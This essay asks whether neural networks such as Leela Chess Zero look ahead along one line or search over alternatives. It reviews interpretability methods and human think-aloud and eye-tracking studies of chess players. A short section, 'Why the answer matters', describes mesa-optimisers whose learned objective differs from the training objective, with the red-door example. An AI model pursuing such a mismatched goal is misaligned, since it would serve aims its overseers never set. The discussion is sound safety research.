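# Telling single-line look-ahead from search over alternatives in trained neural networks

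## What single-line look-ahead and search are, and why they are hard to tell apart

Look-ahead, in chess and other games, means working out future moves in order to choose the present one. Search means working out several possible futures, judging where each one leads, and choosing by comparing those judgements. Programmers have written both into chess programs for decades. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings come from training on examples, and some networks now play very strong chess in a single pass through that chain, with no search program attached. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found evidence that one such network computes future moves when choosing its present one, though nobody programmed it to. It is harder to tell whether the network computes one future or compares several, and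 the same question comes up for networks that push boxes, find paths or write text.

### One position and four ways to choose a move

The position below is a simplified version of a puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use as their running example. Capital letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's (K for king, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight, P for pawn). It is White's turn.

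```
8  r . . . . . . k
7  p . . . . . p p
6  . . . b . . . .
5  . . . . N . . .
4  . . B R . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . P P P
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White has two tempting first moves. The rook on d4 can take the undefended bishop on d6, which leaves White a bishop ahead. The better move is to play the knight from e5 to g6 with check, although it looks like a blunder because the pawn on h7 can take the knight. Black's only legal reply is to make that capture, which opens the h-column in front of the black king, and the rook then moves across to h4 and gives checkmate.

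A *move* here is one action by one player, so the mate takes three moves, first White's, then Black's, then White's again. A *line* is a sequence of future moves, and the *principal variation* is the line in which both sides play their best moves. The knight jump and the bishop capture are *candidate moves*, and a candidate together with its continuation is a *branch*.

A network that plays the knight to g6 might be using a *multi-move pattern*, a learned association between features of the current board and a good move. For example, a knight move to g6 often wins when the enemy king is on h8, a bishop or queen covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-column. The pseudonymous researcher p.b., who later wrote *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), described this possibility in the comments on Jenner's post about the paper, which has the same title. On p.b.'s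 account, the network would at first play the knight move too often, then learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can retreat to h6 and block the rook's check, or when a black knight guards h4. The network would need to represent where the pieces are and which squares they can reach, but not the board after the knight moves.

In *single-line look-ahead*, the network works out the future along one branch (knight to g6, pawn takes, rook to h4, mate) and uses the result to help choose the first move. So it must represent at least one future move and something about where that move leads, and the outcome must be able to affect the choice of first move. It needs no such representation for the bishop capture. If the mating line turns out to fail, the network can fall back on a move that is usually safe, such as taking an undefended piece. Jenner gives nearly this example, one promising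 line plus a heuristic "safe" alternative, to show how look-ahead could exist without search. This description doesn't specify the order of the computation. In an interview with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner described two algorithms that the paper does not distinguish. One starts from an attractive future checkmate and works back to what prepares it. The other starts from the moves available now and works out a good follow-up to each.

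In *parallel scoring* the network works out both branches independently. The prospect of mate raises the score of the knight move, and the prospect of an extra bishop raises the score of the capture. The two scores interact only at the output, where the higher one determines the move. The network must therefore represent both lines of play at once and keep them separate. A commenter under Jenner's post thought this quite feasible because networks tend to have spare computing power, so one that can look ahead once should be able to do it several times in parallel.

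*Search*, in the strict sense, also works out at least two branches and evaluates where each leads, but then something inside the network compares the evaluations, and that comparison determines the choice. Here mate on one branch can make the extra bishop on the other irrelevant, or a refutation on one branch can direct more computation to the other.

All four mechanisms pick the knight move, and they also agree when the position changes. If the black bishop is on d2 instead of d6, the white rook can still take it, but the mate no longer works. The bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check, leaving White a knight down for nothing, so taking the bishop is now the better move. A network with a well-trained pattern has learned this exception. A network with single-line look-ahead finds the block and falls back on the capture. Parallel scoring gives the knight move a low score, and search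 compares losing a knight with winning a bishop. Because all four mechanisms produce the same pair of answers, a network that switches moves correctly gives us little evidence about which one it uses.

### Where the definitions are in dispute

People disagree about two of these borders, and the disagreements affect which experiments count as evidence.

For p.b., look-ahead differs from pattern matching in its generality. A look-ahead algorithm combines move prediction with position evaluation, so it can handle a tactic that was absent from its training. If no training game had a piece block the rook's mate on h4, a pattern-based network might be able to work out where a bishop can go but would still fail to apply that here, whereas a look-ahead network would run through the moves and find the block. Jenner replied that this is a spectrum. A network could learn the trick for these exact squares.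 It could also learn a version that covers the mirror image, with the king on a8, or one in which the h7 pawn is "effectively pinned", so that any piece (not just a knight) can land on g6. As the pattern becomes more general, it gradually turns into an algorithm. Jenner guessed that the chess network was somewhere in the middle.

To distinguish look-ahead from pattern matching, p.b. proposed a thought experiment in which a network is trained to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, but one type of tactic is removed from the mate-prediction examples only. A network that looks ahead should still recognise those mates, because it can play through the right moves and inspect the result. Jenner objected that the two predictions would share most of their computation, so a narrow tactic might carry over from one to the other without any look-ahead. That seems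 right for narrow tactics, but the objection does not hold for broad enough ones, so there is still something to measure even if pattern matching and look-ahead lie on a spectrum with no sharp border. p.b.'s main complaint still stands, however, because finding that a network uses information about h4 does not show look-ahead when matching a good enough pattern also requires that information. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, concedes that experiments of this kind on the same network cannot definitively establish whether it plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

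The other dispute is over look-ahead and search. Some readers of the Jenner paper saw no principled difference. No line of play is guaranteed to happen, they pointed out, so search is just look-ahead done on several lines, and why would a network bother to evaluate a line at all except to compare it with another? Jenner and colleagues treat comparison as a further ingredient. They state that they did not test whether the network compares lines, and they call their finding look-ahead for that reason. (Jenner strongly suspects that it does sometimes compare them, on anecdotal evidence.)

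The stricter usage is better for experiments. A network can have a reason to evaluate a single line without comparing it with anything, since it can play something safe if the line fails. Experiments can test whether a network also compares lines, and a looser definition would ignore that difference. The stricter usage is still awkward for parallel scoring, because the output stage picks the highest score, which one could fairly call a comparison. This report calls it parallel scoring if the branches interact only in the final conversion of scores into probabilities, and search if the evaluation of one branch changes what the network does about another before that point.

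Other writers define search more broadly. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) note that the textbook cases generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to narrow the field. They measure the narrowing in bits. Going from 2^N candidates to one takes N bits, so picking one move out of thirty-two takes five. But these bits don't have to come from a list of candidates. A chess player who notices a threat can rule out every plan that ignores it without examining those plans one by one. So failing to find stored candidate moves in a network does not rule out every kind of search. The four explanations above all concern moves and lines because those are what experimenters have been able to examine.

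### The network in most of the chess experiments

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine built around a neural network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of Leela's current networks, which added more than 100 points to its Elo rating (the standard scale of playing strength) and brought tournament wins over Stockfish, the engine usually ranked first. Jenner and colleagues studied the internals of an earlier and smaller network called T82, and later researchers have mostly used the same one. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts from a larger Leela network, but notes that the interpretability results it draws on come from the smaller one. Those results may not carry over to the larger network.

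T82 is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Leela keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, and 15 layers update these numbers, called *activations*, one after another. Each layer contains 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. A head assigns a weight to every ordered pair of squares, 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights in all. A large weight from h4 to g6 would mean that the head moves much of the information stored at h4 to g6. Because each square has its own activations, experimenters can examine what the network stores at a particular square, and in T82 that information is often related to the square.

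Leela has two outputs. The value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the policy output gives a probability to each legal move. For the policy output, the network computes a raw score for each pair of source and target squares, using only the final activations on those two squares. In the example, the score of the knight move therefore comes from e5 and g6, and the score of the bishop capture from d4 and d6. If Leela scored the moves in parallel, information about the mate would have to reach e5 or g6, and information about the free bishop would have to reach d4 or d6, but the network would not need to bring the two together until the last step, whereas a search would need to do so earlier.

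In tournament play, the engine also searches outside the network, which is easy to confuse with look-ahead inside it. The engine runs *Monte Carlo tree search*, an ordinary program that builds a tree of future positions and calls the network at each new one. The policy output suggests which moves to explore, the value output estimates how good the resulting position is, and the program passes that estimate back up the tree to steer its next visits. The engine then plays the first move it has visited most. As *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains, this lets search overrule the policy output's initial preference. If the policy output favours taking the bishop, a few visits to the knight move will reveal the mate, and the program will shift its visits to that move. The studies of look-ahead switch the tree search off. The network then processes one board in a single pass, so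 any look-ahead has to happen within that pass. Even so, a bot using only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

The outside search still affects the network because it supplies the training target. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, training pushes the policy output towards the share of visits that the tree search gave each move, and the value output towards the result of the game. In effect, the network learns to guess in one pass what a search would have found. This could be a reason to expect a small search inside the network. But a network trained this way should look as if it searches whatever happens inside it, so that appearance is weak evidence of an internal search.

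The architecture also limits the computation, because information in a transformer moves only from one layer to the next and Leela has only 15 layers. NicholasKees and janus point out that a transformer cannot run the same layer twice. If a search needs to evaluate positions at several stages, training must build a separate evaluator for each stage. That favours shallow parallel calculations over long sequential ones. *Searching for Searching for Search* further argues that a single pass can only approximate an open-ended search through a series of heuristics, which makes the distinction between searching and merely reacting less clear. The limit rules out examining anything like the thousands of positions that an ordinary engine does, but not comparing two lines of three moves each, which is the modest kind of search at issue here.

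### Probes, patching, ablation and log odds

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen piece of information out of a network's activations. For example, a researcher might train a probe on thousands of puzzles to predict the square of White's second move, which is h4 in the example. If the probe succeeds on new puzzles, the activations contain that information in a readable form. But a probe can also succeed by computing the answer itself, so researchers train the same probe on a copy of the network with random settings and check that it does much worse. A more serious weakness is that the network may contain the information without using it. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with its target. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe for "king safety" that might really track the number of pieces on the board.

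*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher runs the network on two boards that differ in one small way, such as the example with the black bishop on d6 (the clean board) and the same position with the bishop on d2 (the corrupted one). The researcher then runs the network on the clean board again, but overwrites the activations at one layer and one square with those from the corrupted run. If the knight move loses much of its probability, the overwritten activations held information that the network needed and that differed between the boards. A crude change, such as adding a black pawn that attacks g6, would affect even the simplest pattern-matcher, so Jenner and colleagues looked for changes that altered Leela's choice but barely changed the output of a much weaker network. Patching can also miss an effect that the network spreads over many places,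 and Cruz found that probes could read the opponent's moves in cases where patching gave no conclusive sign that they mattered.

*Ablation* is a cruder method in which researchers remove a component, usually by setting it to zero, and measure how the network's output changes. The component can be a whole attention head or just one of its 4,096 weights, such as the one that carries information from h4 to g6. Worse play after an ablation is weak evidence on its own, because almost any interference with a network can hurt its play. Jenner told Filan that subtracting what a probe had found often hurt performance, but that random changes to the activations did similar harm. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the effect of one intervention with the effects of others of the same size elsewhere in the network.

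Researchers usually report the damage in *log odds*. If the network gives a move probability p, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. An intervention that lowers the log odds by 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%, or from 90% to 67%. The reason for using this scale lies in how the policy output turns raw scores into probabilities. Write z for the raw score of a move. Its probability is e^z divided by the sum of the same quantity over all legal moves, and from this it follows that

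log odds of the knight move = z(knight) − ln(sum of e^z over all other moves).

Taking 1.5 off the knight move's score therefore lowers its log odds by exactly 1.5, wherever it started.

The second term makes it hard to tell whether a network is comparing lines. Suppose the knight move and the bishop capture each have a probability of 50%, and an experimenter damages only the capture's branch, lowering its raw score by 1.5. The knight move's raw score stays the same, but its probability rises to 82% because the probabilities must add up to one. A network that weighed the capture, rejected it and switched to the knight move would show this rise, but so would a network that scored the two lines in parallel, or one that scored each move by a pattern without any look-ahead.

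Most of the early experiments avoided this problem by using positions without rival moves. Jenner and colleagues kept to puzzles with one clearly best line and an obvious reply, because looking for a future move inside a network requires knowing which move to look for. Such puzzles can't show whether the network compares alternative moves.

### Why the answer matters

Some of the interest comes from curiosity about how a network can play so well without searching. The rest comes from AI safety, where internal search has received particular attention since *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). That paper calls a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective, and explicitly represents that objective itself. Whether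 a system qualifies depends on its internal algorithm, not its behaviour. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but only its designer did any optimising.

Training is itself a search through possible settings of the network. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimiser*. If it produces a network that also searches, they call that network a *mesa-optimiser*, or learned optimiser. They worry that its objective may not match the one used in training. In their toy example, designers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. If it has learned to search for red things, it will then pursue the wrong goal as skilfully as before.

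The four explanations fit this definition to different degrees, even though they all lead to the same chess move. A network that matches a multi-move pattern does not meet the definition, just as a bottle cap does not. Single-line look-ahead is a kind of planning, but it works out only one plan, so there is hardly a space to search. Whether parallel scoring qualifies depends on how one reads "searching". A network that compares evaluated lines clearly satisfies the search half of the definition.

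Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe objectives that worry them. Single-line look-ahead could also matter on its own. A commenter under Jenner's post suggested that if researchers could identify the future actions that justify an AI's present ones, they could detect a dangerous plan without finding an explicit goal. Jenner granted the point but doubted that researchers could get that far from the chess results, which come from a small set of deliberately tactical positions in a game with simple, fully known rules.

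The other half of the definition is an explicit objective. Researchers have come closest to reading a whole algorithm off a network's settings in the box-pushing game Sokoban, where Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out a planning-like procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Jenner thinks Leela is unlikely to have an explicit objective. The network could compare lines using chess-specific rules of thumb at every step, without containing anything that represents winning the game.

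## Counting candidate moves in what chess players say while they think

Chess players' thinking is hidden too, but a researcher can ask a player to talk while choosing a move. Psychologists call the transcript a *think-aloud protocol*. It records which moves the player mentioned and in what order. The order is especially useful here because someone who looks at one move, then another, then returns to the first may well be weighing the two against each other.

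### De Groot's experiment

The method comes from the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot, who ran his sessions between 1938 and 1943. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1965) lists six grandmasters among the players, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. The others were four masters, two Dutch women's champions and ten weaker players, from experts down to club players. Some sessions took place on the ships carrying players to and from a tournament in Buenos Aires.

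The player turned away while de Groot set up a position from a real game, then turned back and had to choose a move as if in a tournament. De Groot told the player to say everything that came to mind, right or wrong, because failed attempts mattered as much as good ones. He had no tape recorder and wrote it all down by hand. If a player was silent for long, he asked what they were thinking. The session ended only when the player made a move on the board, because players often announced a choice and then kept thinking.

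Nineteen players saw the position that de Groot labelled A, with White to move.

```
8  . . r . . r k .
7  p p . . b p . p
6  . q b . p n p .
5  . . . n N . B .
4  . . . P . . . .
3  P . N Q . . . .
2  B P . . . P P P
1  . . R . . R K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White has 56 legal moves, and the winning one is to take the knight on d5 with the bishop on a2. If Black recaptures with the other knight, White's knight captures it and attacks the queen, which leaves White a piece ahead. So Black has to recapture with the pawn, which blocks the bishop on c6 and leaves the knight on f6 tied down. The lines that prove a forced win are rather deep and hard to find, but a player can choose the capture without working them all out. Most of the weaker players instead had trouble considering giving up a strong attacking bishop for a knight at all, and many of them never mentioned the move.

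### Turning a transcript into counts

A researcher analyses a transcript by drawing a tree. Each candidate move (psychologists call it a *base move*) starts a branch, and the replies and follow-ups the player mentions extend it. De Groot then gave each candidate a letter and wrote down the letters in the order the player considered the moves.

Assigning a new letter is easy when the player switches to another candidate. It is harder when the player may have returned to the start of the same one, because players often repeat the first move just to keep their place while they run through the replies. De Groot therefore also required some sign that the player's view of the problem had changed, such as a new judgement of the position, a general remark or a pause. Each letter in the sequence is a *fresh start*, but the move finally played doesn't count as one.

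Suppose the fresh starts run A, A, B, A, C.

| Count | How to get it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct candidate moves | Count the different letters | 3 |
| Fresh starts | Count all the letters | 5 |
| Runs | Count neighbouring repeats of a letter as one | 4 |
| Immediate re-investigations | Fresh starts minus runs | 1 |
| Non-immediate re-investigations | Runs minus distinct candidates | 1 |

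The second A is an immediate re-investigation, because the player goes straight back to the same move. The third A is non-immediate, because B came in between. It follows that

fresh starts = distinct candidates + immediate re-investigations + non-immediate re-investigations,

or 5 = 3 + 1 + 1, which is a handy check on published figures.

The remaining counts describe the branches. If the five starts reach 3, 5, 2, 7 and 1 moves ahead, the greatest depth is 7 and the mean depth is 18/5 = 3.6. If there were no side branches and repeated moves are counted each time, the player mentioned 18 moves in all. If this took six minutes, the rate is three moves per minute.

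The number of distinct candidates measures breadth, but a player can consider many moves without comparing them. One of the women's champions came close to this in position A, where she considered nine different moves in 28 minutes and never returned to one after leaving it. Immediate re-investigations show persistence with one branch, and a player using single-line look-ahead could make any number of them.

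Non-immediate re-investigations come closest to showing comparison. In the same position, the master Lodewijk Prins returned to the bishop capture three times after looking at other moves, and then played it. Such returns don't prove that a player compared the moves' values. A player might return to A because a defensive idea noticed in branch B also works against A, which passes information between the branches without comparing their values. A player can also compare moves without returning to any of them, by remembering how A, B and C turned out and picking the best.

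De Groot used another sign to detect some of these silent comparisons. If the move played was not the last one examined, the player probably chose it because the later ones were no better. This happened in about 15% of all the protocols, but in only one of the nineteen for position A. In position B, a difficult endgame, it happened in three of six. Position A has a clear win, and a player who has found a win has little reason to compare it with other moves. The puzzles in the early look-ahead experiments on Leela had the same drawback.

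The number of returns follows a similar pattern. Players averaged 1.4 non-immediate re-investigations in position A and 3.8 in position C, a messy tactical position. De Groot thought players could choose a move in position C only by trying moves out and weighing the results.

### Progressive deepening and Kotov's tree

Across 46 protocols, de Groot's players started analysing a candidate move about nine times on average, but considered only four or five distinct candidates. Roughly half of their starts therefore returned to a move they had already examined. De Groot called this pattern *progressive deepening* because players usually looked further ahead the next time or considered more replies.

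The master Nico Cortlever gave a good example in position B, where he made fourteen fresh starts on seven candidates in fifteen minutes. The move he finally played brought a rook over to attack a pawn. He first mentioned it only in passing. When he examined it properly, he found an annoying reply for White and turned to two other moves. He then came back to it and saw that White's reply lost the pawn. After considering more alternatives, he found that he could follow the rook move with a pawn advance on the king's side ("Maybe not so crazy"), and he explored that line further. Then he glanced at two more moves, dismissed them as slow or passive, and played the rook move.

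De Groot divided think-aloud protocols into four phases: orientation, exploration, investigation and proof. A player may put a move aside after a single disappointing line in the early phases, but wants more certainty in the later ones. This saves effort because the player analyses a move thoroughly only once it is clear that the choice may depend on it.

On de Groot's account, a player puts a move aside when it yields less than the player hopes to get from the position. If the other moves also disappoint, the player lowers those hopes and reconsiders the rejected move. A good result can also raise the player's hopes, so that the player keeps a satisfactory move as a minimum and looks for something better. In both cases, the result of one branch changes what the player does about another, which meets the strict definition of search even if the player never says that one move is better than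 the other.

The Soviet grandmaster Alexander Kotov, by contrast, wrote in *Think Like a Grandmaster* that "all candidate moves should be identified at once", as Exeter Chess Club's *Chess and Psychology* quotes him. He said the player should list them mentally before analysing any of them, and then examine each branch of the tree only once. Kotov thought that going back showed a lack of confidence and wasted time on the clock.

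By de Groot's rules, a player who followed this advice would make exactly as many fresh starts as there were candidate moves. The two numbers matched in only two of the 46 protocols. These figures do not refute Kotov, because he was giving advice and not describing what players do. Exeter Chess Club points out that not all strong players work this way, and that the method suits sharp tactical positions best. De Groot regarded the absence of returns in some weaker players' protocols as a shortcoming in how they organised their thinking.

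This contrast matches a distinction made earlier for networks. A player who obeys Kotov works out each branch separately and brings the results together only at the end, which is parallel scoring done one branch at a time. A player who uses progressive deepening lets the results from one branch affect the work on others along the way. Both players may consider the same four candidates to the same depth and choose the same move, so only the order of their fresh starts would distinguish them.

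### Whether stronger players consider more

In position A, the grandmasters calculated only slightly deeper than the experts, though De Groot had expected a larger difference. The grandmasters' greatest depth averaged 6.8 moves and the experts' 6.6, and the grandmasters considered 4.2 candidates on average to the experts' 3.4. But four of the five grandmasters chose a move that would almost certainly have won the game, and none of the five experts did. De Groot concluded that grandmasters mainly see sooner what a position is about.

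The psychologist Dennis Holding objected in 1985 that, with five players in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in depth. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) partly addressed this objection with protocols from 48 Swiss players on the same position, twelve at each of four levels. The masters had an average Elo rating of 2317, and the weakest group, Class B, averaged 1699. The table gives the averages from both studies.

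| Position A | De Groot: grandmasters | De Groot: experts | Gobet: masters | Gobet: experts | Gobet: Class A | Gobet: Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct candidates | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Fresh starts | 6.6 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 8.6 |
| Immediate re-investigations | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Non-immediate re-investigations | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
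| Total moves mentioned | 35.0 | 30.8 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Greatest depth | 6.8 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Mean depth | – | – | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Moves per minute | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 |

Gobet found no reliable difference between skill levels in greatest depth or in total moves mentioned, but mean depth rose by about 0.6 of a move for every 200 rating points. The deepest line, 23 moves, came from a Class A player. Gobet guesses that this player couldn't judge the positions along the way and had to carry on until a very simple endgame appeared.

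The Swiss masters also considered fewer candidates than the Class A players and tended to stay with a move once they had started on it. They averaged 1.1 non-immediate returns, against 3.7 for the Class A players. That difference was not statistically significant, but the groups did differ reliably in the largest number of separate visits a player made to a single move. I think the position explains these figures better than a general tendency for stronger players to compare less, because masters are more likely to see the win and then have nothing left to compare.

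Results from other positions support the view that the position matters a great deal. In 2004, Campitelli and Gobet used complex positions and found that skill strongly affected depth, speed and the number of moves generated. Some of their values for strong masters were ten times those in earlier studies. But Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, describe a Canadian player whom Charness followed for nine years. The player's rating rose from 1600 to 2300 with no significant increase in depth of search.

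Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's procedure on two positions with 22 players, ranging from Class A players to six grandmasters. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the other players, and both groups searched substantially faster than players in the earlier studies. Connors and colleagues still concluded that their results supported de Groot's overall view.

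The most recent set of counts comes from Przewoźnik and Biela (2024), in *Thinking Aloud Indicators in Chess Players' Complex Problem-Solving in a Three-Move Experiment*. Sixteen strong Polish players, with an average rating of 2229, had to find three moves in a row in a complicated position while the experimenter replied for Black. The nine indicators were:

- total moves mentioned,
- fresh starts,
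- distinct candidates,
- runs,
- how often the player took up the most examined candidate,
- the longest unbroken series on one candidate,
- the greatest depth,
- the time taken,
- whether the chosen move was good.

Before the first move, the players averaged 5.25 distinct candidates, 13.2 runs and a maximum depth of 14.8. Subtracting candidates from runs gives about eight non-immediate returns per player, far more than in any of de Groot's three positions. The players did most of their analysis before the first move, and by the second the average number of candidates had fallen to 1.9.

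Stronger players mentioned more moves before the first move (the correlation with rating was 0.61) and made more fresh starts (0.60), but they did not consider more candidates (−0.13). Przewoźnik and Biela count six of the eight correlations as meaningful, although only four are significant at the usual threshold. Only three players found the good first move. They averaged 83 fresh starts, compared with 54 for the others, but with so few players the difference could be chance. As in Gobet's study, greater skill was associated with more work on a few candidates rather than with more candidates.

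### Playing the first move that comes to mind

Most of this counting might seem pointless if strong players simply play the first move they think of. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) had players think aloud and rated the first move each one mentioned. These moves were much better than randomly chosen legal moves, which fits the idea that experience supplies a good candidate before any calculation begins.

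Calculation can still improve the choice of move. In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) used chess software to score both the first move that players mentioned and the move they chose after further thought. Experts and weaker players both improved on their first idea, on easy problems as well as hard ones. In de Groot's protocols, the grandmaster Reuben Fine found the winning capture in position A only after six minutes of thinking about other things.

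A player's final choice can also match their first idea for several reasons. They may think of A and play it at once, using a pattern or looking ahead along a single line. Or they may think of A, search the alternatives B and C, find them worse and go back to A. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the player considered in between.

### How far to trust the transcripts

De Groot gives four reasons why protocols are incomplete: some steps never reach awareness, some pass too quickly to be spoken, some thoughts are hard to put into words, and players sometimes keep quiet about a mistake they have just noticed. The amount left out varies among players. Euwe talked easily and fully, Alekhine gave little more than a summary, and Salo Flohr repeatedly fell silent. Savielly Tartakower, who was also a chess journalist, spent part of one session making noncommittal remarks suitable for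 publication.

Because of these gaps, the moves a player mentions are better evidence than the moves a player leaves out. Saying A, then B, then A again is evidence that the player returned to A, but mentioning only A is weak evidence that the player never considered B, since a master might reject B in half a second without a word. The counts are therefore closer to minimums than to exact totals, especially for experts, whose thinking may be the quickest and least verbal. Eye-movement recordings can pick up some of what players don't say.

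Talking may also change how players think. Most of de Groot's players felt it slowed them down, partly because they had to name squares and pieces where they would normally have thought "he takes, I take, check". De Groot believed it also made their thinking more conscious and orderly. Euwe and Cortlever considered their protocols fairly typical of their normal thinking, but the task was unnatural for more intuitive players and hindered them.

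Orderly talk could create an appearance of search. A player who would normally just take the knight might feel obliged to mention a few alternatives and say what was wrong with them. De Groot found that players seldom openly compared two moves until the final phase, shortly before deciding, and he suspected that this phase contained a good deal of rationalisation. The most explicit comparisons in the protocols are therefore among the least trustworthy. A mid-session return to a move already considered, which leads to new analysis and sometimes to a new verdict, is better evidence of search.

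The standard defence of the method comes from the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. As Przewoźnik and Biela summarise it, saying aloud what one's inner voice already says may slow a task slightly but should not alter the thinking. The defence covers plain reporting but not explaining oneself to a listener, so Przewoźnik and Biela trained their players beforehand and avoided questions such as "Are you checking any options?", which would suggest that players ought to check some. Critics reply that not all thinking takes the form of an inner voice. In 1993 Jonathan Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks found that talking aloud made people worse at puzzles that depend on sudden insight, though not at puzzles they could solve step by step. If the same is true in chess, what players say is more reliable evidence of the lines they calculate than of how they first thought of a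 candidate move.

De Groot coded his transcripts largely by personal judgement and admitted that some boundaries were arbitrary, such as the one between orientation and the examination of moves. Neither Gobet nor Przewoźnik and Biela report that a second person coded the same transcripts, so there is no figure for how often two coders would agree. The published arithmetic also contains slips. Gobet gives the overall average of non-immediate re-investigations as 1.2 in one place, but the averages for the four groups imply about 2.25. The identity given earlier yields 2.2 (10.2 fresh starts minus 4.8 candidates minus 3.2 immediate re-investigations), so the 1.2 is an error.

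Comparing the studies gives a rough idea of which counts depend most on the coder. The average number of distinct candidates was 4.8 for de Groot's nineteen players in position A, 4.8 for Gobet's players and 5.25 for Przewoźnik and Biela's. The average number of fresh starts was 8.4, 10.2 and 59 respectively. Przewoźnik and Biela used a harder position, but they also counted every branch of the tree as a fresh start, whereas de Groot required a pause, a remark or a change of judgement. A looser rule increases the number of immediate re-investigations because it splits one long look at a move into many short ones. It doesn't change the number of non-immediate ones, because those require the player to consider another move and then return.

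## Eye movements, time limits and fitted models in studies of human players

Researchers can also study players' thinking without asking them to describe it. They have recorded where players look, shortened their thinking time, and fitted computer models to the moves they choose. These methods help because players can sincerely say they are looking for alternatives while their eyes stay on the parts of the board related to the idea they already have.

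### From a fixation to a move

A person looking at a chessboard moves their eyes in jumps, separated by rests called *fixations* that last about a quarter of a second each. An eye tracker films the eye and estimates where on the screen it is pointing. Matching that point to a square is relatively easy. In Sheridan and Reingold's *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2013), each square on the screen was about seven times as wide as the tracker's largest error.

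It is harder to infer what a player is thinking from where they look. Chase and Simon (1973) pointed out in *Perception in Chess* that eye movements show only roughly where the sharp centre of vision is aimed, not which pieces a player sees from the corner of the eye or what the player learns from them. Eye movements, like speech, probably reveal less of what the best players consider, because an expert may take in several pieces in a single fixation. Gobet and Charness describe experiments in which experts made fewer fixations than intermediate players, spread them more widely and looked more often at empty squares between pieces. Experts also seemed to take in two attacks on a king at once, while weaker players took them in one at a time.

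One square can also belong to several lines. In the earlier puzzle with the knight sacrifice, White's rook on d4 takes part in both the bishop capture and the mate. A player who looks at the rook could be thinking of either line.

The Soviet psychologists Oleg Tikhomirov and E. D. Poznyanskaya made some of the first recordings of chess players' eye movements in the 1960s. Herbert Simon and Michael Barenfeld then wrote a program that reproduced the main features of an expert's eye movements during the first five seconds with a position. The program moved its point of focus from one piece to another that attacked or defended it, without looking ahead. So when a player's eyes jump from a knight to the pawn that can take it, this is weak evidence that the player is imagining the capture.

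Players' first fixations seem to reflect recognition more than calculation. Gobet and Charness report that experts' first five fixations, which take little more than a second, already fall on relevant squares more often than those of intermediate players. Later fixations are better evidence of what a player is considering, if the rival ideas in the position involve different squares.

### A familiar solution that hides a better one

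The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that a familiar method can stop people from seeing a better one. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, from a German word for a mental set. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which people had to measure out 100 units of water using jugs that held 21, 127 and 3 units. The answer is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After several problems with the same kind of answer, most people kept using the method even when a quicker one was available. When only the quicker one worked, many said the problem couldn't be solved, although people without the earlier practice solved it quickly.

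Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tested the Einstellung effect on chess experts in two 2008 papers, *Inflexibility of experts* and *Why good thoughts block better ones*, and reviewed both in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010). They showed players a position in which White had two ways to force mate, and asked for the faster one. Both begin with a queen check on e6 that drives the black king into the corner on h8. One is the *smothered mate*, which all good players know. White sacrifices the queen to trap the king behind its own pieces, then mates with the knight on the fifth move. In the other, which is less familiar, White moves the queen to h6, threatening mate on both g7 and h7. Black can't stop both, so White mates on the third move.

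In a second version of the position, a black bishop stands on h5 instead of c6. It now guards f7, where the knight would give mate, so only the shorter solution works. The table shows how many players at each level found it.

| Skill level | Both mates possible | Only the shorter mate possible |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
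| Class A | – | 63% |
| Class B | – | 13% |
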